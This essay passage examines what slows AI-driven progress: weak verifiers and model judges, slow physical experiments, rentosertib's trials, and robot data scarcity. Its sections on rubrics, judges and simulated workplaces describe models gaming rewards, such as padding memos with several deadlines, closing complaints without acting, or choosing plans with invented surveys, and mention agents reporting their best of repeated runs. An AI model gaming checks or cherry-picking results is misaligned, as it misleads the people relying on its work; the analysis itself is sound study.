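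*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's tests to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The report finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says they remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

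The speed of progress may differ too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and noted that tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Together, these results suggest that a quick test speeds up progress, but that models can improve without one.

Part of the improvement probably comes from skills that carry over. An agent that programs well can use code to draw a floor plan or clean up a spreadsheet. Developers also try to create feedback for tasks that lack it.

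### Building a test where none exists

The simplest substitute for a quick test is a written marking guide, or rubric. Suppose a model has to write a memo advising a tenant who wants to end a lease early. A lawyer writes a guide that gives four points for finding the clause that allows it, three for the right deadline, two for warning that unpaid rent would invalidate the notice, and one for plain language. Another model scores each attempt against the guide. If one memo earns seven points and another four, but neither is good enough to send, a pass-or-fail check would reject both and the model would learn nothing from them. With the scores, training can favour the better memo.

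A model can earn these points without giving good advice. A memo that lists three possible deadlines can earn points for including the right one, but it is useless to the tenant. Once the lawyer notices this trick, she can subtract points for wrong deadlines, but the model may then learn another. The model also has no reason to do anything the guide leaves out, such as telling the tenant that staying until June would save money.

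Developers can instead ask a *model judge* to score the whole piece of work, or to choose the better of two. They then don't have to write a guide for every task, and the judge can reward qualities that are hard to list. But training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so if long, confident answers get high scores, the model will learn to write them whether or not they are right. DeepSeek limited its use of a scoring model in training R1 because of this problem.

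The two research agents in Kirgis's study could consult AI reviewers. One reviewer, a copy of the agent's own model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) separately concludes that the same tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

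The stricter reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though the papers needed new data or a different method. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because a model that judges research better than it does research could supply the reward for further training. But their study can't establish that the AI reviewers were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. In METR's tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

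Human judgment is also an inconsistent standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A model trained to predict these decisions would learn some of the reviewers' tastes along with their knowledge.

A *simulated workplace* tests what an agent does as well as what it writes. The developer builds an imitation company with an inbox, a customer database, and colleagues and customers played by models. The agent might handle a complaint about a double payment, and a program then checks whether the customer received the right refund. The simulation brings back an automatic check and lets thousands of copies of the agent practise at once.

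The agent can learn bad habits from a poor check or unrealistic simulated people. If the program checks only that the complaint is closed, the agent can close it and do nothing else. If the simulated customer always calms down after a second apology, the agent will learn to apologize twice. Developers can correct such habits by comparing practice with the behaviour of real customers, but then they have to wait for real results again.

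### More candidates and no better choice

These imperfect tests limit what a large group can contribute. Suppose $N$ agents each write a marketing plan and a judge picks one. If the true quality of the plans and the judge's scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, the expected quality of the chosen plan is

$$\rho\, m_N$$

standard deviations above the average plan, where $m_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. A perfect judge has $\rho = 1$, and a judge whose scores have nothing to do with quality has $\rho = 0$.

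| Correlation of scores with quality | 10 plans | 100 plans | 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect judge choosing between two plans would reach 0.56, which is more than the judge with a correlation of 0.1 reaches when choosing among 10,000. The weaker judge would need tens of millions of plans to match it. Improving the judge therefore helps far more than adding agents.

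Extra candidates can also make the choice worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a trick that always earns the judge's highest score, such as an invented survey of satisfied customers. Such a plan is unlikely to appear among ten candidates but almost certain to appear among 10,000, and the judge will then choose it. Epoch AI's agents exploited a similar effect on purpose when they repeated their training runs and reported the best scores.

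People can't do the choosing fast enough to keep up with a large group of agents. Grading a research paper as carefully as Kirgis's experts did takes days. If each paper took two days, a thousand would occupy one expert for about eight working years. The agents in that study left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of compute does not explain why they failed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

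A group of agents can still save time by dividing such work, but it needs a better test to choose better, and agents might eventually help to build one. METR tried a version of this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

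## Experiments that take physical time

Some tests give clear answers but take months or years, and an agent that thinks faster doesn't make them finish sooner. A chemist can test whether a plastic seal lasts a year in the heat by leaving one in an oven for a year. Cells have to grow before anyone can count them, and doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether a drug slowed their disease.

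### What unlimited thinking saves

Suppose scientists on a ten-year research programme spend three years planning experiments and analysing results, and seven years waiting for experiments to finish. If AI agents did all the planning and analysis instantly, the programme would still take seven years. It would be about 1.4 times as fast, whether there was one agent or a million. This is Amdahl's law again, with the experiments as the work that agents can't share.

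The waiting time has two parts, which respond to different remedies. Let $H$ be the time spent thinking, $R$ the number of rounds of experiments that follow one another, and $L$ the length of a round. The programme then takes

$$T = H + R\,L.$$

In the example, $H$ is three years, and the seven years of waiting could be seven rounds of one year each. Agents can bring $H$ close to zero. They can lower $R$ by choosing better experiments, and a laboratory can lower it by running more experiments side by side. Lowering $L$ requires a different kind of experiment, such as one that uses a more sensitive instrument.

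Suppose the chemist wants the highest temperature at which the seal survives a year, and it could be any of 128 values. With one oven, she tests a temperature near the middle of the remaining range each year. Each result rules out half the remaining values, so she has the answer after seven years. With $m$ ovens, she can split the remaining range into $m+1$ parts each year, so she needs $R$ years, where $R$ is the smallest whole number for which $(m+1)^R$ is at least 128.

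| Ovens | Rounds | Seals tested | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 years |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 years |
| 11 | 2 | 22 | 2 years |
| 127 | 1 | 127 | 1 year |

Extra ovens save up to six years here, twice as much as unlimited thinking, but no number of ovens shortens the wait to less than a year.

### When one experiment has to wait for another

The chemist can run everything at once because she can list all the possible tests in advance and there are only 127. Many projects branch too much for this. Suppose a biologist has to find which of 20 proteins causes a disease, then which of 20 molecules blocks it, then which of 20 doses works. In sequence, that takes three rounds and 60 experiments. To do it in one round, she would have to test all $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations, and a fourth stage with 20 options would raise the number to 160,000.

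Good judgment can make the single round small enough to run. If agents can narrow each of the three stages to its three most likely options, 27 experiments cover every combination. If they leave out the right option at any stage, the biologist has to start again.

Other experiments are run in sequence for safety. Doctors give a new drug to a few people before they give it to hundreds, and more laboratory equipment doesn't change that. Some results also suggest an experiment that nobody would have planned in advance.

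### Amodei's estimate and the case for slower change

Amodei names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, complexity, human constraints and physical laws. Complexity limits prediction in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow until predictions fail, and even enormous computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Human constraints include the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.

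He still expects powerful AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend more on talent than on long experiments, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, he concludes that a much larger number of capable researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

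The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because discoveries often seem overdue in hindsight, when everyone knows which of many odd facts about bacteria was worth pursuing. The delay may also reflect a lack of tools, not only a lack of insight.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take a minimum time and scientists have to repeat them at least a few times. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In terms of the formula, he thinks $R\,L$ has a minimum for any one project, but he sees no firm limit on how many projects can run at once.

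The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change, with AI's effects on society taking decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own pace. Part of the reason for delay is that companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

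Slow adoption can also slow invention. In his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI must now learn by doing, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. A car company learns about rare dangers by driving, but it can't put many cars on the road until it has dealt with those dangers.

Both sides accept that things outside AI limit how fast it can change the world, but they disagree about whether more capable AI loosens those limits. Amodei expects that it will, for instance by helping to improve the clinical trial system. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, says that many of the limits lie outside AI systems and applies the argument even to AI that improves itself. Amodei expects $R$ and $L$ in the formula to fall as AI improves, while Narayanan and Kapoor's position implies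 that they change mostly at the pace that institutions change.

The two forecasts are also about different things. Amodei's covers discoveries and treatments, while Narayanan and Kapoor's covers effects on the whole economy and society. Amodei says medicine is unusual because people generally use a new treatment once it exists, so drug development is a good test of the disagreement. If Amodei is right, the time from choosing a molecule to approval should shrink substantially as AI improves.

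### Six rounds in six months

Automated laboratories let an agent plan experiments, run them and use the results to plan more. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Chemists make proteins this way by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and many other ingredients. The best amount of each ingredient is hard to guess because the ingredients affect one another.

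GPT-5 designed plates of tiny wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected designs that robots couldn't carry out. The robots then filled the wells, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next round. People prepared and loaded the materials, wrote the robots' instructions, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract.

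The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and the last three took two months. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published one, and its yield was 27% higher. Incubating the mixtures one after another would have taken about 67 years.

The reactions accounted for little of the six months, since six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days. Some waiting was inevitable because the robots had hundreds of plates to process, but much of the time probably went on other things. The team had to fix ingredients that clogged or dispensed unevenly, and at busy times incubation stretched to 30 hours because other projects were using the laboratory. A better-organized laboratory could therefore work much faster before the chemistry limited it.

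GPT-5's contribution is hard to isolate. Before the fourth round, the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the best existing mixture. They also supplied better DNA and extract, and the results improved sharply. Smith and colleagues compare the outcome with that earlier mixture. This comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary optimization program would have done with 29,527 tests.

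Adding a second agent had no clear benefit. In the first three rounds, another model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs it scored highly and others from designs it scored low. Costs also fell in two later rounds that had no scoring.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that its results cover one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test.

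### A materials laboratory and a team of agents

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, using specialised programs instead of a general language model. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program used X-rays to identify what they had made. When a recipe failed, the software could propose another. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, although each sample needed hours in a furnace.

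In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. Different kinds of atom occupy fixed positions in the predicted compounds and are mixed at random in the known ones, but the X-ray patterns can look very similar. Ceder defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that people could analyse the samples better.

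The robots had made real powders quickly, but the program that checked them was unreliable, so a faster furnace would only have produced doubtful results sooner. This is another case of an imperfect verifier, in a field where an expert can need more time to check a result properly than the experiment took.

The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse used several agents in its 2025 project Robin to search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Some agents read the scientific literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina to clear away waste, then proposed drugs that might do it. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and another agent analysed the data. One type of drug looked promising, so the agents proposed a second set of drugs and a test of how the first one worked. This led them to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan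 already use for glaucoma.

The whole project took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper, so each round can have lasted only weeks. But the agents' reasons for choosing the second set of drugs depended on the first results. Success in cultured cells also doesn't establish that ripasudil helps patients. That would require a clinical trial, which would take much longer than a round of cell experiments.

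### Rentosertib and the speed of traffic

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that the company usually selects a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules along the way.

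That saves one to three years, but the later stages have not sped up to match. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "You're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The table combines the company's plan with dates for the first patient trial from *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*.

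| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | End of 2019 |
| Phase 2a trial, with 12 weeks of treatment | April 2023 to August 2024 |
| First patient in Phase 3 takes the drug | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins Phase 3 | November 2028 |
| First Phase 3 results | December 2029 |
| Possible approval | September 2030 |

Insilico Medicine announced the first Phase 3 dose on September 9, 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Under the company's plan, the drug would reach patients nearly 11 years after the target was chosen. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved perhaps 18 months.

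The year of treatment is only part of the remaining wait. Each of the 320 patients takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the main measure is the annual decline in how much air they can breathe out, as GeneOnline reports. Recruiting the patients takes another 26 months, with each of the 47 hospitals having to find only about one patient every four months. Twice as many hospitals could cut recruitment to about 13 months, without any advance in AI or biology.

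A trial can also trade patients for time, within limits. Suppose a drug slows the decline by $d$ millilitres a year. After $T$ years, the treated and untreated groups differ by $dT$ on average. If $\sigma$ is the random variation between patients' measurements, the number of patients needed to detect the difference is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(dT)^2}.$$

Halving the length of the trial therefore quadruples the number of patients needed, if the random variation stays the same. If 320 patients are just enough for a one-year trial, a six-month trial needs 1,280 and a three-month trial needs 5,120. At the planned rate of recruitment, finding the extra patients would take far longer than the time saved. A short trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts.

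The formula supports part of Amodei's case, because a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly or uncertainly. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID within nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. If AI finds much stronger drugs, their trials could be smaller and faster without any change in how patients' bodies work.

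Insilico has tried to save a round of testing by skipping the usual medium-sized trial, Phase 2b, in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The Phase 2a trial had only 71 patients in four groups, about 18 in each. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group with the best result and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. If chance produced much of that difference, the company may not find out until the end of 2029, whereas a Phase 2b trial might have revealed it earlier.

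According to *AI Meets IPF*, no drug discovered with AI had made it through clinical testing when rentosertib's Phase 2a results appeared in 2025. A success for rentosertib would show that AI can find a new target and a useful drug for it. It would provide much less evidence about whether AI can shorten trials, since this trial follows a conventional design.

### How far prediction can replace experiments

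Prediction has already replaced some slow experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape within minutes to hours, while measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. It was trained on more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had measured over about half a century. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though in a narrow field. There is no comparable collection of data on what new drugs do in whole patients, and every new entry would require a trial.

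Even simple predictions about patients can fail. Bristol Myers Squibb tested another drug for the same lung disease, admilparant, in about 1,255 people for 52 weeks. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that 60 milligrams twice a day significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of 120 milligrams was not statistically significant. Most people would have expected the larger dose to work at least as well. The company gave no effect sizes, so the two doses may have differed little, but it needed the trial to learn which dose would produce a significant result.

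Better prediction can still help by reducing the number of failed trials. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials, a company needs ten programmes on average for each success. A model that raised the rate to three in ten would cut that to about 3.3. Each trial would take as long as before, but patients would get a working drug sooner if the company could afford only a few programmes at a time.

Researchers can also replace a slow measurement with a faster one. The chemist with the plastic seal could raise the temperature. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C increase, so at 40 °C above normal the seal would age a year in about 23 days. But the extra heat may start reactions that would never happen in normal use.

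The protein project had a similar problem, because its tiny wells were quick to test but let in less oxygen than larger tubes. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, at 0.29 grams per litre compared with 3.04 in tubes. A search based only on yield in the wells could easily have discarded it. The team chose, partly by hand, a varied set of mixtures to retest in tubes, which made the search slower but more reliable.

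For human ageing, the fast substitute is a "clock" that estimates a person's biological age from the proteins in their body. *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, a Wall Street Journal article (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), reports that six such clocks showed biological ages up to six years lower in patients who took rentosertib. Zhavoronkov, who helped write the study, said it would still take a decade to prove that the drug slows ageing. Amodei hopes for reliable measures of this kind because they would let researchers try many treatments without waiting decades for each. Researchers first have to follow people for years to learn whether a drug that lowers a clock's estimate also keeps them healthier. If it does, later trials could use the clock and finish much sooner, at least for drugs that work in a similar way.

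## Why robots learn slowly

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. In 2026, for example, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while the robotics company Generalist presented a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row as an achievement.

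### Why reasoning came first

Moravec thought evolution explained the difference. Natural selection had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to work on abstract thought. In his view, reasoning seems harder than perception and movement because people are worse at it.

Erdil (*Moravec's paradox and its implications*, 2024) adds that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in our genes. By his count, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while a record of the connections in one brain would take about 100 terabytes. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's design, its methods of learning and some basic instincts. Erdil expects AI to lag where those methods are old and mattered greatly for survival, and to do well where it can learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. In December 2024 he predicted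 that AI would automate much of mathematics and software engineering before car repair, plumbing or surgery. The prediction has held up so far, but it doesn't tell us much about evolution's role, because mathematics and code also have more data and quicker tests.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks will seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Recognizing objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning solved much of the problem around 2012. The essay suggests that AI reasoning may depend on whether a verifier exists and how much is known about the subject. If the same is true of movement, robots lag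 mainly for the reasons Sara Hooker gave, and evolution adds little to the explanation.

*AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* points out that robotics has also had fewer researchers and less money than the rest of AI. Money explains less of the gap now. By late November 2026, venture investment in humanoid robots that year was more than double the full-year record set in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

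### One turn of the learning loop

A *robot policy* is the model that turns what a robot senses into movements. To train a policy to put a cup in a sink, developers usually begin with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025) quotes a colleague who describes operators repeating a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Two hundred demonstrations of 20 seconds take about 67 minutes to record, not counting the time to put the cup back. By contrast, models trained on mathematical proofs could use ones that mathematicians had already written for other reasons.

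Next, a computer adjusts the policy until the policy can predict the operator's movements from the images. More chips speed this up, as they do for a language model. But a small error can take the robot into a position that no operator demonstrated, so the developers have to test the policy on a real robot.

Each trial on a physical robot takes seconds or minutes, and unlike a wrong step in a proof, a wrong movement can damage the gripper or hurt somebody. Developers therefore limit where the robot's arm may go and how it may move, and people usually stay nearby. Even successful attempts wear down motors and joints.

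Someone then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Lean can check a proof automatically, but a kitchen has no equivalent check for whether a cup is in the sink. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge success from camera images, using about 1,000 examples for each task. That works for questions such as whether a drawer is open, but judging whether a shirt is neatly folded would be harder.

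Finally, the cup has to go back where it started. A proof checker restores an earlier state from memory, but a person or a second policy has to move the cup. Zhou and colleagues trained such a policy on about 100 demonstrations. It sometimes failed, for instance when an object fell off the table, and the system then called a person.

One automated station ran about 500 attempts in 24 hours and needed help three times. By comparison, an evaluation of the OpenVLA policy took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. Setting up the station for a new task took a person one to three hours.

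Even at five hundred attempts a day, measuring small improvements is slow. A robot that fails once may succeed on the next try, whereas Lean returns the same result every time it checks a proof. Developers need about 3,200 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that a change has raised the success rate from 90% to 92%. One station would take almost two weeks to test both versions.

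AI agents can now manage much of this loop. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs to reset the scene and judge success, with corrections from people. The agents then worked alone, reading the research literature, changing the training code and testing the results on real robots. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, with up to eight tries allowed for each success. A single agent with one robot took a little over an hour and a half to get close to a perfect score on the pin task. The loop can therefore run quite fast once a narrow task has a reliable check and reset.

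In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) built a similar system and found that the agents' tools needed constant checking, because trained policies and data collection routinely fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't. The system could run without an operator, but in the one series of policies Yu measured, it was no better than a person at choosing which version to keep.

### The 100,000-year data gap

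A language model starts practice with a great deal of knowledge from text. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates how far robots are from having anything similar. He converts the text and images used to train a large model into the time a person would need to read or view them, and gets about 100,000 years. Text alone gives a roughly similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take a person 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

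In an interview with UC Berkeley News, republished by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that eight hours of remote operation give only eight hours of data. The largest set of robot data he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many operators had collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up with chatbots.

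The comparison is loose, because a year of reading and a year of folding towels don't contain the same amount of information. Successive images from a robot's camera are nearly identical, so a model may learn less from an hour of robot data than from an hour of text. But developers often start a robot policy from a model already trained on text and pictures, so the policy doesn't need robot data to learn what a cup is.

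The rate of collection can also change. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* works through a more hopeful calculation. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 2, and it counts only ten useful tokens for each second of robot data. One robot would need over 6,000 years of continuous work. The essay raises this to 70,000 years, because no robot does something informative every second. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for each year of robot data, and a further factor of ten from videos of people:

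$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}.$$

The project would cost about a billion dollars. The two factors of ten are the weak part of the argument, as the essay partly acknowledges. They hold only if simulation and video can replace most robot data and their benefits multiply. If the hard part is the contact between the gripper and the object, and neither simulation nor video captures it accurately, the same fleet would need 70 years.

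董 (2026), in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, reports a lower estimate of the target from Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot: about 100 million hours, or 11,400 years. His estimate is for a robot that understands open-ended instructions and succeeds at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time without special preparation. Nobody has trained such a robot, so both his figure and Goldberg's are educated guesses.

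In May 2025, six roboticists held a public debate in Atlanta on whether data would solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Goldberg, who moderated it, accepts that data-driven methods will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about how long that will take and what to do in the meantime. He would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they do it.

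### Five sources of robot data

Each of the main sources lacks something that another provides.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Records the robot's exact movements | An hour of work gives an hour of data |
| Wearable devices | People work at natural speed, in many places | A hand and a robot move differently |
| Internet video | Huge amount and variety | No exact movements or forces |
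| Simulation | Limited mainly by compute | Contact between objects is inaccurate |
| Working robots | Real conditions, paid for by customers | The same few tasks again and again |

Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but a flat picture doesn't show precisely where a fingertip is or how hard it presses. Companies therefore pay people to wear recording equipment. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a start-up that offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the work with cameras in the cleaners' caps.

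Generalist has gone furthest in collecting training data with wearable devices. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes its "data hands", pincers that record small movements and images while people wear them to do manual tasks. The company trained its November 2025 model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of such activity, and its April 2026 model, GEN-1, on more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. The largest example Goldberg gave a few months earlier was one year.

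GEN-1's general training used no robot data, and the model then learned each task from about one hour of robot data. On three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums), the average success rate was 19% for a version of GEN-0 without the general training, 64% for GEN-0 with it, and 99% for GEN-1. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people can replace much of the robot data. The further rise to 99% had several causes, since Generalist also used more compute and improved its methods. The tasks were simple, and the company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

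A newer version needs even less data for a new task. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) reports that GEN-1.5 can try a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do, so the short demonstration still depends on all the earlier training data.

These results weaken Goldberg's estimate, which counted only video paired with robot movements. They may also close the gap, depending on how fast the collection grows. Generalist added about 230,000 hours in five months. At that rate, it would need 180 years to reach Yao's 100 million hours. If its total kept doubling about every five and a half months, as it did between the two models, it would reach that total in about three and a half years. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and each doubling requires twice as many people wearing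 the devices or twice as much of their time.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims in a heading that robotics is "no longer limited by data". A year later, Oana Jinga of the warehouse-robot company Dexory told Lichtenberg that the industry still didn't have enough data. Both companies have something to sell, a trained model in Generalist's case and data in Dexory's.

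Robots that collect data on the job could pay for their own training. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. But a robot must be useful before anyone will employ it. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in an interview with Understanding AI.

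A model may learn little about new tasks even from a large fleet of working robots. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that customers want success rates of at least 97%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to keep the task and surroundings the same. The robot then rarely encounters anything unfamiliar. As it improves, it also produces fewer failures to learn from. Raising its success rate from 90% to 99.9% cuts failures from one in ten attempts to one in a thousand. The electronics company Xiaomi took about four months to raise the success rate of a policy for placing nuts from 90.2% to 98%.

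Variety matters because small changes can combine in so many ways. The same essay uses 18 numbers to describe the position of a two-armed robot on a moving base, and six more for each object. If each number can take only ten values, a robot and one object have $10^{24}$ possible arrangements. No fleet could try them all, so developers have to look for the minority that matter.

### Why walking transfers from simulation and handling does not

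Simulation seems to offer a way around the shortage, since simulated robots don't wear out and a program can reset them instantly. It already works for walking. Understanding AI reports that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had a simulated copy of its robot attempt to walk millions of times, which gave it years of experience in a few hours. The real robot could then walk with the same policy. Skild trained a policy for four-legged robots on the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice, and one robot using it kept moving after engineers had sawn its legs in half.

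A simulator divides time into short intervals. For each one, it calculates which surfaces touch, what forces they exert and how everything moves. For walking, most of the important quantities, such as the weight of each limb and the strength of each motor, are known or easy to estimate. The feet touch the ground in only a few places, and a robot that lands slightly badly can correct itself with its next step.

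Handling an object depends on details that nobody can measure well. Goldberg lists contacts that change from moment to moment, tiny deformations, and friction caused by microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

A simple grip shows the problem. Two fingers press on opposite sides of a glass, each with force $F$. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other, the glass stays up only if

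$$2\mu F \ge mg,$$

where $mg$ is its weight. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons, and a policy might learn to use 3.5. If the real glass is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, it takes 5 newtons, and the robot drops the glass every time.

Developers reduce this sim-to-real gap by randomising the simulator. They change the friction, weights, lighting and camera positions from one practice attempt to the next. If $\xi$ stands for all these settings and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the success rate of policy $\pi$ under them, training looks for the policy with the highest average,

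$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,],$$

instead of the one that does best in a single simulated world. With $\mu$ varying between 0.3 and 0.6, the policy would learn to press with at least 5 newtons, and the wet glass would be safe.

That solution fails when different objects need different treatment. Suppose the robot may also have to handle a full paper cup of the same weight, with $\mu = 0.5$, that crumples at 4 newtons. No fixed grip suits both the cup and the wet glass. The robot has to tell them apart by sight, or sense the object starting to slip and tighten its grip. It can practise this only if the simulator models slipping and crumpling roughly right. Cloth is harder still, because it can fold in countless ways and every fold changes where it touches itself.

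The Allen Institute for AI tried randomisation with 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 different settings. According to Understanding AI, the resulting policy could do several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers used only rigid and hinged objects, and left cloth, food and tight insertions for later. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed doubted that simulation alone would be enough.

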